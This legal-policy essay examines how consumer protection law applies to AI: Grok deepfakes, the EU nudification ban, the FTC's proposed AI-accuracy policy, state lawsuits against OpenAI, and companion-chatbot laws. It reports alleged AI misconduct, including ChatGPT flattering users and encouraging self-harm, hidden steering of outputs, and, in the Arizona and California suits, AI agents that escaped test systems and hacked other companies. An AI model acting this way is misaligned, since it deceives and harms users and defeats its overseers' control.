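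In its complaint, Virginia criticizes the design of Grok, whose published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a child, but its legal claim is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. Virginia calls X's January announcement that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes misleading, because users could still do this elsewhere. The state can win on that claim without putting a dollar value on anyone's distress. The claim would fail if the companies had promised nothing, even if Grok had produced the same images.

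### Free speech objections to the removal duty

The First Amendment allows some laws against publishing intimate images. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that in 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing them under strict scrutiny, which requires a law to restrict no more speech than a compelling purpose demands. The law met that standard because it defined the images precisely, punished only intentional sharing without consent, and made exceptions for subjects such as news, medicine and education.

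The federal crime of publishing intimate images has many of the same limits, but the removal duty does not. A platform must remove an intimate image published without the person's consent, and the statute's text makes no exception to this duty for matters of public concern. A politician could therefore use the duty to have a newsworthy intimate photo removed.

Platforms also have a strong reason to remove lawful images. If a platform thinks a request has only a 1 percent chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to $531. Removing the image poses little legal risk, because the Act protects platforms that take material down in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal and sets no penalty for false requests. Copyright law, which has a similar removal system, provides both safeguards.

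Defenders of the removal duty can reply that it covers a small and usually recognizable category of images and that requests must be signed. Speed matters because a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall thousands of copies of a fake nude. The words "reasonably comply" also leave room for honest errors. These are good reasons for a short deadline, but they don't justify letting people knowingly file false requests without penalty. Congress could add an appeal and a penalty for false requests made knowingly without slowing genuine removals.

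No court appears to have ruled on the removal duty, but xAI has challenged a Minnesota law that restricts the tool itself. The law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, prohibits developers and website operators from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI argues that the ban restricts protected speech. A district judge refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Masnick considers the ban far too broad.

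### The European Union bans the tool

On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban that targets AI tools directly. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text of the AI Act, which prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

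According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the EU ban allows providers to sell systems that have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Without this allowance, a literal reading of the ban could cover almost any powerful image generator, because some user will eventually get a forbidden picture out of it.

"Adequate" raises the same difficulty as "reasonable" did in LabMD's order. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, and the public can comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Developers already face the fines without final guidance on which safeguards are adequate. They also can't be sure whether the ban covers the bikini pictures, since its text refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit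 activity.

The EU ban took effect about eleven months after the flood of Grok images. Lawmakers could move quickly because they were already amending the AI Act for other reasons. The Take It Down Act took longer. In October 2023, a Texas student circulated fake nudes of girls at his school, including Elliston Berry, who later campaigned for the bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced it in 2024. Publishing such images became a federal crime 19 months after the incident, and the removal duty began 12 months after that. The removal duty began more than eight years after pornographic deepfakes first spread online in 2017, and the EU ban took effect about nine years after.

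Enforcers did not have to wait to use broad consumer laws. Baltimore sued under its existing ordinance within about three months of the flood of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, while Virginia and Oregon took almost eleven.

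## The FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy and state anti-bias laws

The broad wording that let Baltimore sue quickly over Grok can also serve opposite purposes under officials with different priorities. In March 2022 the CFPB told its examiners that a bank's discrimination could be an unfair practice. Congress had not changed the relevant wording by July 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy under which an AI company could break the law by adjusting its system to prevent discrimination without telling its users.

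### An order from the President

The Trump administration first tried to stop state AI regulation through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and an attempt to put the ban in a defense bill also failed. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

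The order's only example was Colorado's 2024 AI law. Trump was concerned that the law's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could make models give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, replied that no state law then in effect required companies to build ideological bias into their models.

The FTC did not issue a final statement when the 90 days ended on March 11, 2026, although some websites report that it did. It proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and left it open for comment until July 31. The agency does not appear to have finalized it by early December. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC means to apply Section 5, and the agency could not fine a company merely for ignoring it.

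### From advertising to deception

The FTC begins with how AI companies advertise. It cites slogans such as "truth-seeking AI companion", which xAI has used for Grok, and concludes that the companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to aim for the best output their technology and resources allow.

Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarizes the FTC's argument. Users have learned to trust AI on health, money and relationships, and the FTC cites a figure that they accept its answers without checking more than 90 percent of the time. Users therefore reasonably expect a system to put accuracy first unless the company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers its system toward another aim without telling users is likely to deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains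 a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.

The company's reason for the steering makes no difference, whether it is profit, public pressure, the developer's own politics or a wish to obey a state law.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance. It finds that two factors in the ranking favor men, worries about liability in Colorado, and removes those factors without telling the employers who use the software. On the FTC's theory, the company has probably deceived those employers, because they believed they were getting its best prediction.

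That conclusion assumes that removing the factors made the ranking less accurate. If the factors reflected past managers' prejudices, removing them could improve the predictions, just as one of Gillis and colleagues' mortgage models was both fairer and more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

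It may also be impossible to tell which ranking is better. If the only record of performance is ratings from prejudiced managers, the old ranking will match those ratings more closely even if it is worse at finding good workers. *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that "accuracy" in the FTC's proposal could mean faithfulness to the training data or to reality.

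### Why the FTC chose deception over unfairness

The FTC took no position on whether hidden steering is also unfair. To prove unfairness, it would have to show substantial injury. Sayyed (2026), who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that an answer a user finds politically slanted is closer to emotional harm, which ordinarily doesn't count. Sayyed adds that the agency would have to weigh benefits such as safety and compliance with other laws.

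In an unfairness case based on the hiring example, the FTC would have to compare what employers lost through slightly worse predictions with what applicants and employers gained from the change, which it would not have to do in a deception case. The company might well win on that comparison.

But the FTC does need a misleading claim or omission, and AI companies seldom promise that their systems have no other aims, so it has to infer that promise from general advertising. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the commissioners rejected a similar inference in *International Harvester*. FTC lawyers had argued that offering a tractor for sale implied a basic level of safety. The commissioners replied that treating pure silence as deception would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

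Sayyed objects that much of the advertising is puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody takes literally. If an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement, the FTC needs evidence of what consumers understood, such as a survey. The 90 percent figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they believe about how developers train the models. The FTC concedes that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against other aims, such as brevity and clarity.

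### Honest errors and adequate warnings

Under the proposal, a made-up court case in a chatbot's answer is not deceptive if it results from the limits of the technology, but a company may be acting deceptively if it misstates how often this happens, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

A company that steers its system deliberately can avoid liability by telling users that the system puts certain aims ahead of what they ask for or would expect. The notice must be clear and conspicuous. Neither a sentence in the terms of service nor a single notice that later advertising contradicts would be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be.

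The hiring software company could probably comply by stating above every ranking that it leaves out some predictive factors to reduce differences between men and women. Arnold & Porter find it unclear whether a more general notice would be enough, such as one stating that the output is designed to comply with anti-discrimination law.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces a general ban on unfair commercial practices, has acted on a kind of error that the FTC mostly does not pursue. In June 2025 it opened an investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent false information. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings. It imposed no fine and did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law.

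The Italian officials had an easier task than the FTC has set itself. Few people dispute that chatbots make things up, so the officials could ask for a better warning without deciding which answers were biased.

### Colorado's revised law

The Colorado law that Trump had singled out never took effect because the state replaced it first. The 2024 version would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, in important decisions. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. On April 27 a federal court barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law, or any legislation amending it, until the state had finished writing rules and the court had ruled on the constitutional challenge.

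In May the legislature repealed the law and passed Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the bill requires disclosures about automated decision-making and gives consumers new rights. Moriarty adds that it uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as its standard for bias, in areas such as housing, employment and lending. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The April order may delay enforcement because the order also covers amending legislation.

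The FTC objects that the law could make an AI company liable for discrimination that results from how a customer uses its product, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). A developer might respond by changing accurate output that a customer could misuse. That worry is reasonable for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot know every decision customers will use it to make, but less reasonable for hiring software, whose seller knows what employers will use it for.

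Colorado treats a violation of its law as a deceptive trade practice, so a company could face a deception claim from the state for ignoring the law and one from the FTC for changing its system to comply without disclosing the change.

### Whether Section 5 displaces state law

Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, or by regulating a field so completely that it leaves the states no room. It did neither in the FTC Act, and every state has its own consumer protection act. The FTC therefore relies on a conflict between state and federal law. If a Colorado law forced a company to deceive its customers, the company could not obey both that law and the FTC Act, and the FTC Act would prevail.

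However, the hiring software company can obey both by removing the two factors and telling employers that it has done so. Sayyed and Moriarty make this point, and it badly weakens the FTC's claim, because the agency's own proposal lets companies avoid deception by disclosing what they do.

The FTC could argue instead that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of Section 5 because it pressures companies to make changes they will struggle to explain to users. Courts have become less willing to accept such arguments, and Moriarty notes that Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The FTC wrote only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, and did not identify a duty in Colorado's law that a company could not fulfil openly.

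EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can displace the state laws and that Congress has repeatedly declined to do so. EPIC also accuses the FTC of discouraging companies from obeying state law by threatening to sue them if they do. EPIC somewhat overstates the FTC's lack of power, because federal agencies can sometimes displace state law with binding rules. In 1985, for example, an appeals court upheld the FTC's Credit Practices Rule, which banned loan terms that state law permitted.

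But the FTC would need a rule of that kind to displace Colorado's law on its own authority, and it would first have to show that the deception was prevalent. Sayyed found that the FTC based its claim that companies secretly distort facts on a single news article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Since *Loper Bright*, judges do not have to defer to the FTC's reading of Section 5, and a judge might also apply the major questions doctrine to an attempt to override state AI laws.

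### Free speech and vague terms

In *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for the think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that most of a chatbot's answers are not advertising, so the First Amendment protects them as fully as it protects a newspaper or an encyclopedia. In 2004, FTC chairman Timothy Muris declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the agency could not have done so without evaluating the news itself. In 1922, the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and freedom from political bias, a much more explicit promise than any the FTC cites from AI companies.

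The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the government may not adjust the mix of views on a social network in order "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". The case did not decide whether training an AI model is protected expression. TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argue that it is protected in much the same way, because developers choose what a model learns from and how it should answer.

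The FTC's examples weaken its legal position. They concern "equity", the correction of historical injustices and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed observes that when a chatbot refuses a user's request without disclosing its safety reason, it also steers her away from what she wanted. The exemptions may be good policy, but the FTC would need evidence that users expect the exempted hidden aims but not the ones in its examples. Without that evidence, a judge could conclude that the agency was punishing a viewpoint.

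The FTC also admits that the line between bias and accuracy "may be difficult to draw". The Third Circuit accepted a lenient notice standard for Wyndham because Section 5 regulated its business practices, but courts demand more precision when a rule restricts speech. ICLE objects that the FTC gives only a few simple examples of practices it would consider illegal.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint comment with EFF, explains why a clearer definition would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. Accuracy is easy to measure in software that diagnoses a disease, because doctors can establish who has it, but most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. A chatbot also has no neutral original state to preserve, because developers have to choose which answers to reward before the model is useful.

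### The case for the proposal

The proposal makes the most sense as a policy about what companies claim about their models, not about the models' answers, and Moriarty reads it this way. On this reading, a developer could give its chatbot any political slant as long as it did not promise otherwise. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for legal, financial and medical help.

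Hidden steering can deceive people. If a chatbot claims to give impartial mortgage advice but favors lenders that pay its developer, the customer cannot tell from the answer. TechFreedom agrees that this could be deceptive. ICLE trusts competition to discipline companies that distort their answers, and cites how quickly Google revised its Gemini chatbot in 2024 after public criticism for drawing America's founding fathers as Black. Competition worked in that case because anyone could see the mistake. It would work much less well against a small bias in the ranking of lenders or job applicants, where a duty to disclose would be most useful.

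Sayyed proposes limiting the policy to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. He would also apply it to every hidden aim, whatever its politics. His version would cover the hiring software if its advertising had been specific enough, but not a chatbot's advice about a marriage.

A 2021 case suggests that courts would accept this approach. The FTC had sued Agora Financial, the publisher of a book about type 2 diabetes. The judge declined to assess the book's medical theories but still found two misrepresentations in its advertising.

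### Who decides what the words mean

Before the FTC had asked the public whether any state law required deception, Trump's order specified what the agency's statement "must explain." Congress had designed the FTC to be harder for a president to direct, with five seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and fixed terms that overlap those of presidents.

In March 2025 Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court held that a president could not fire an FTC commissioner over policy. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court let her removal stand. Commissioners now have good reason to expect that the President could fire them for opposing his policy. When the FTC released its proposal in July 2026, it had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador,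 both Republicans.

A president's control over the commissioners matters less under a sector statute. A new chairman can enforce the Take It Down Act eagerly or hardly at all, but cannot change its 48-hour deadline. Under Section 5, the commissioners decide which practices to call deceptive, and companies often settle before a court can review that judgment. This makes it harder for a company to design a product that will last through several administrations, though defenders of presidential control can fairly argue that someone voters can remove should set such broad priorities.

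The removals also took away the people most likely to object in public. In the Rytr case, the 2024 dissents supplied most of the reasoning for canceling the order a year later. No commissioner wrote a dissent to the accuracy proposal, although Ferguson might once have done so. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (March 2026) cites his 2024 criticism of agencies that announce "de facto rules" through policy statements that are supposed to be nonbinding.

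Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science, vaccines or American history. A new president could start this soon after taking office by replacing commissioners who disagreed, without waiting for their terms to end or for Congress to change the law.

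## State lawsuits over ChatGPT and laws on companion chatbots

While the FTC was considering whether a chatbot's slanted answers deceive its users, states were suing over chatbots that had told users to hurt themselves. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own state court. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, including for teenagers, despite knowing about serious dangers.

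Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states coordinated their suits, share lawyers, and filed complaints containing long identical passages. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan thinks they filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases. Arizona's is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. Texas sued on October 23. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, was funding the Texas attorney general's Senate campaign.

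### What Florida alleges

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, begins with the company's advertising. OpenAI told the public that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida contrasts these claims with suicides, violent attacks that it says the chatbot helped people plan, and false answers. It cites a study that found errors in about 45 percent of answers to questions about the news, but that figure combines several companies' chatbots and is not ChatGPT's own error rate.

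Florida's allegations about testing are more specific. The state says OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google released a competing model, and cut safety testing from months to one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had become too flattering, with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". If OpenAI promised adequate testing and then skipped it, Florida can prove deception by comparing the promise with the company's records. For now, Florida relies mostly on press reports and the accounts of former employees.

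Florida brings ten claims against OpenAI. Three allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under the main terms of the state's consumer protection act. A fourth treats violations of the federal children's privacy law as unfair. The other six include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which do not depend on the consumer protection act.

Florida gives two definitions of "unfair". One comes from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision and, like the FTC's old cigarette factors, uses words such as "immoral" and "unscrupulous". The other is the federal test, which a Florida appeals court applied in 2014. Florida claims in one sentence to meet the federal test and does not estimate the injuries or the benefits.

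The unconscionability claim looks weaker. Under Florida law, a contract is unconscionable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favor the other. Florida can show that users must take OpenAI's terms or leave them. But it mainly objects that ChatGPT is dangerous and that OpenAI misled people about it, which is not a complaint about contract terms.

### Counting violations

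Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Its law counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard is much easier to prove than the recklessness the Supreme Court required for statutory damages in Safeco's case under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. OpenAI could owe penalties even if its reading of the law was reasonable but mistaken, if a judge decided that it should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

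The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a judge treated each of 20,000 children as one violation, the maximum would be $200 million. It would be much higher if each conversation counted as a violation, and far lower if each advertisement did.

### How the October suits divide deception from unfairness

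Arizona makes five claims under its consumer protection law, and Zweifel-Keegan considers them a good guide to the other states' theories. In three of them, Arizona alleges deception. The first is that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store rating. The others are that it hid design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and imitation of human feeling, and that it hid from consumers that AI agents had broken out of its test systems and hacked other companies.

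Arizona makes two unfairness claims about the product itself. One is that OpenAI offers an addictive and dangerous chatbot without adequate testing or age checks. The other is that it provides unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. The advice claim would be hard to win under the federal test, because many people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease could not have afforded a professional, and the benefit to them counts in OpenAI's favor.

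Some states add claims under narrower laws. Arkansas uses its children's and teens' privacy act, and Montana uses its general privacy law, which restricts features that prolong a minor's use without consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about testing AI agents and seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents. Texas combines its consumer protection act with a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Texas seeks $10,000 per violation and a ban on minors using ChatGPT, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

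### Asking a judge to stop new models

Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, and twice as much if the victim was older or disabled. The state has asked a judge to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). It also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values.

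Florida asked for something similar on September 28 in a motion for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. Its lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders have publicly asked the government to restrain them.

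That argument is clever but weak, because a company can support rules for its whole industry without agreeing to an order that binds only itself. The requests also fit the alleged harms badly. A pause on testing future models would address the escaped agents, but most of the states' evidence is about conversations, and the pause would not help a teenager who is talking to the current model. A county judge in Arkansas would also be supervising research that takes place mostly in California.

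The requested terms would also be hard to enforce. A judge could check whether an outside monitor had signed a report, but would have to choose between experts with no agreed measure to decide whether a model will act in line with human values. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling for LabMD does not bind state judges, but they would face the same practical problem.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger safeguards. It also called for policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company".

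OpenAI told Levy (2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*) that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Neither figure resolves the states' main concern, because a low average is compatible with a small group talking to the chatbot for hours, and a student who uses it for homework in the afternoon can also use it for company at night.

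No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the state suits by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the September motion as the latest event in Florida's case. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California are leading a separate multistate investigation into how OpenAI treats those groups. California has already sued over the escaped agents.

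### The cases against Meta

The states had tried this approach on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company, most in a joint federal case and the others in their own courts. They alleged that Meta designed its apps to keep children using them compulsively and told the public the apps were safe.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. In 2024 the judge in the federal case held that Section 230 barred some of the unfairness claims about design features, such as the algorithms that recommend posts. She let most of the claims about Meta's own misleading statements proceed. Section 230 gives a company little help against a deception claim over its advertising, because advertising is the company's own speech.

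In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection act. The maximum was $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. In August, according to Levy, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children. Newsroom America reports that this consumer protection strategy had won $942 million from Meta, but that figure may cover only part of the litigation.

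Meta's settlement showed other attorneys general that juries would be receptive, though it does not bind OpenAI or decide any legal question about chatbots. Kentucky had sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI in January, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes that complaint as a template for other states.

### Is a chatbot that encourages self-harm unfair?

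A death or serious injury is clearly substantial under the federal test. Medical bills also count, but distress alone ordinarily does not. Some of the other harms Florida alleges, such as a loss of critical thinking skills, would be much harder to prove.

The states must also show that the practice caused the injury or was likely to. OpenAI will argue that people who kill themselves usually had several problems, many of which began before they used ChatGPT. But a practice can cause an injury without being its only cause, and Wyndham lost a similar argument about hackers. Chat logs record what the chatbot told a person in the days before a death, which gives the states better evidence than most such cases have.

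OpenAI can argue that a teenager could reasonably have avoided the injury, because it offers parental controls and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. That defense is strongest if a parent set up the account and ignored an alert, and much weaker if the parent didn't know about the account. Florida alleges that children can enter a false birth date or use ChatGPT without registering. In 2016 a federal judge held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for purchases their children made inside apps, partly because parents could not avoid charges they did not know were possible. A teenager in a crisis would also struggle to judge advice from a chatbot that has been agreeing with him for weeks.

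The weighing of benefits against harm depends on which practice the states challenge. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that would detect suicidal plans, stop the usual conversation and direct the user to a crisis line. The safeguard would cost $5 million a year to run and would interrupt two million harmless conversations, such as those with novelists and nursing students, at a cost to users of $1 each, for a total of $7 million. If a judge values a life at $13 million, close to the figure that federal transport officials use, then preventing one death a year is enough to make the omission unfair.

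If experts convince the judge that the safeguard has only a 40 percent chance of preventing one death a year, the expected injury falls to $5.2 million and omitting the safeguard is lawful. The safeguard could also cause harm, because a lonely person may stop talking when the chatbot recites a phone number. Researchers would need to measure that effect before anyone could be confident in the result.

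ChatGPT's value to students and programmers does not enter this calculation, because they would still have it with the safeguard in place. But Florida often describes the unfair practice as "designing, offering, and maintaining a dangerous product", which lets OpenAI count all of the product's benefits. The state would do better with its narrower allegations, such as the lack of age checks or the week of testing before GPT-4o's launch. Even then, longer testing has a drawback, because it delays a better model for all of its users.

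### Free speech and Section 230 as defenses

OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. Courts have often protected books that contain dangerous information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to readers who relied on it and needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms. In 1997, however, the Fourth Circuit allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help murderers.

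Unlike a book, a chatbot responds to one person and may have a record of that person's state of mind. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of the app's characters, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. A federal judge in Florida accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

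Her doubt may not last, because readers can have a constitutional interest in words no matter who or what wrote them. A law banning chatbots from criticizing the governor would surely violate the First Amendment. A better argument for the states is that they can regulate a harmful design without banning any idea. An order to detect suicidal users would fit that argument better than Florida's request to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language. A complete ban on minors would also stop them from asking about algebra, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

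Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that "another" party provides, but not for information the company is even partly responsible for creating. ChatGPT composes its own sentences, so OpenAI looks much more like an author than a forum host. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. OpenAI could reply that the chatbot only reworks its users' prompts and other people's writing. That reply is most plausible when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page, and least plausible when it composes a personal message to a teenager. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

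Neither defense helps much against the claim that OpenAI lied about its testing. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and OpenAI wrote the advertisements itself. The states therefore have good reason to lead with the deception claim, but winning it might only require OpenAI to change its advertising. To change the chatbot, they need to win on unfairness or product liability.

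### California and New York regulate companions

Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which chatbot problems they might address by statute. Some states had already passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, along with some video game characters and voice assistants. A covered company must have a procedure, published on its website, to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the company must disclose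 that the bot is not human.

If companies know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses.

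ChatGPT probably falls within this definition. The test is what a chatbot is *capable* of, and ChatGPT converses like a person and can remember earlier conversations. People use it for more than work, so the exclusion for productivity tools should not apply. OpenAI could still argue that a general assistant does not meet social needs just because some users treat it as a friend.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship that remember past interactions to personalize new ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. They must also tell users that they are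 not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours during a long one. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day.

A dedicated companion app clearly meets New York's definition, but it is uncertain whether ChatGPT does. Its memory satisfies one condition, and some of its conversations are personal. OpenAI would say that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship and that it markets the product mainly for work and study. Florida's evidence about flattery and imitation of human feeling would help New York on this point, as would any advertisement promoting ChatGPT as someone to confide in.

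In 2026, Connecticut passed SB 5, a broader law on AI and online safety that includes companion chatbots. A developer that serves the whole country therefore has to check one chatbot against several state definitions, and may find it simpler to follow the strictest one everywhere.

These laws would make some of the states' claims easier. A plaintiff who shows that a company had no procedure for suicidal users does not have to estimate the value of a life or the harm from interrupted conversations. But SB 243 mainly requires a company to have a procedure, so a company with a poor one can argue that it complied. The law also preserves other legal duties, so following it would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit over a death.

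### Children's data under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. It covers commercial websites and online services that are directed to children or have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child. They must notify parents, get their verifiable consent before collecting the data, let them review it and keep it secure. They may not require a child to give more information than an activity needs. The FTC can seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general can sue in federal court, but parents cannot sue under the act.

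A general assistant such as ChatGPT is not directed to children, so the claim depends on what OpenAI knows about its users' ages. Florida alleges that the company knows children use ChatGPT and can lie about their age. That may not be enough, because a company can know that some of its millions of users are under 13 without knowing that a particular user is. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI kept collecting data from a user who had mentioned being in fourth grade.

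Florida argues that breaking the federal COPPA rules is an unfair practice under Florida law, rather than suing under COPPA itself. It also disclaims any federal claim, which should help it keep the case in state court. Congress barred states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with COPPA. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* that state claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids are not inconsistent with it, but that ruling does not bind Florida's judges.

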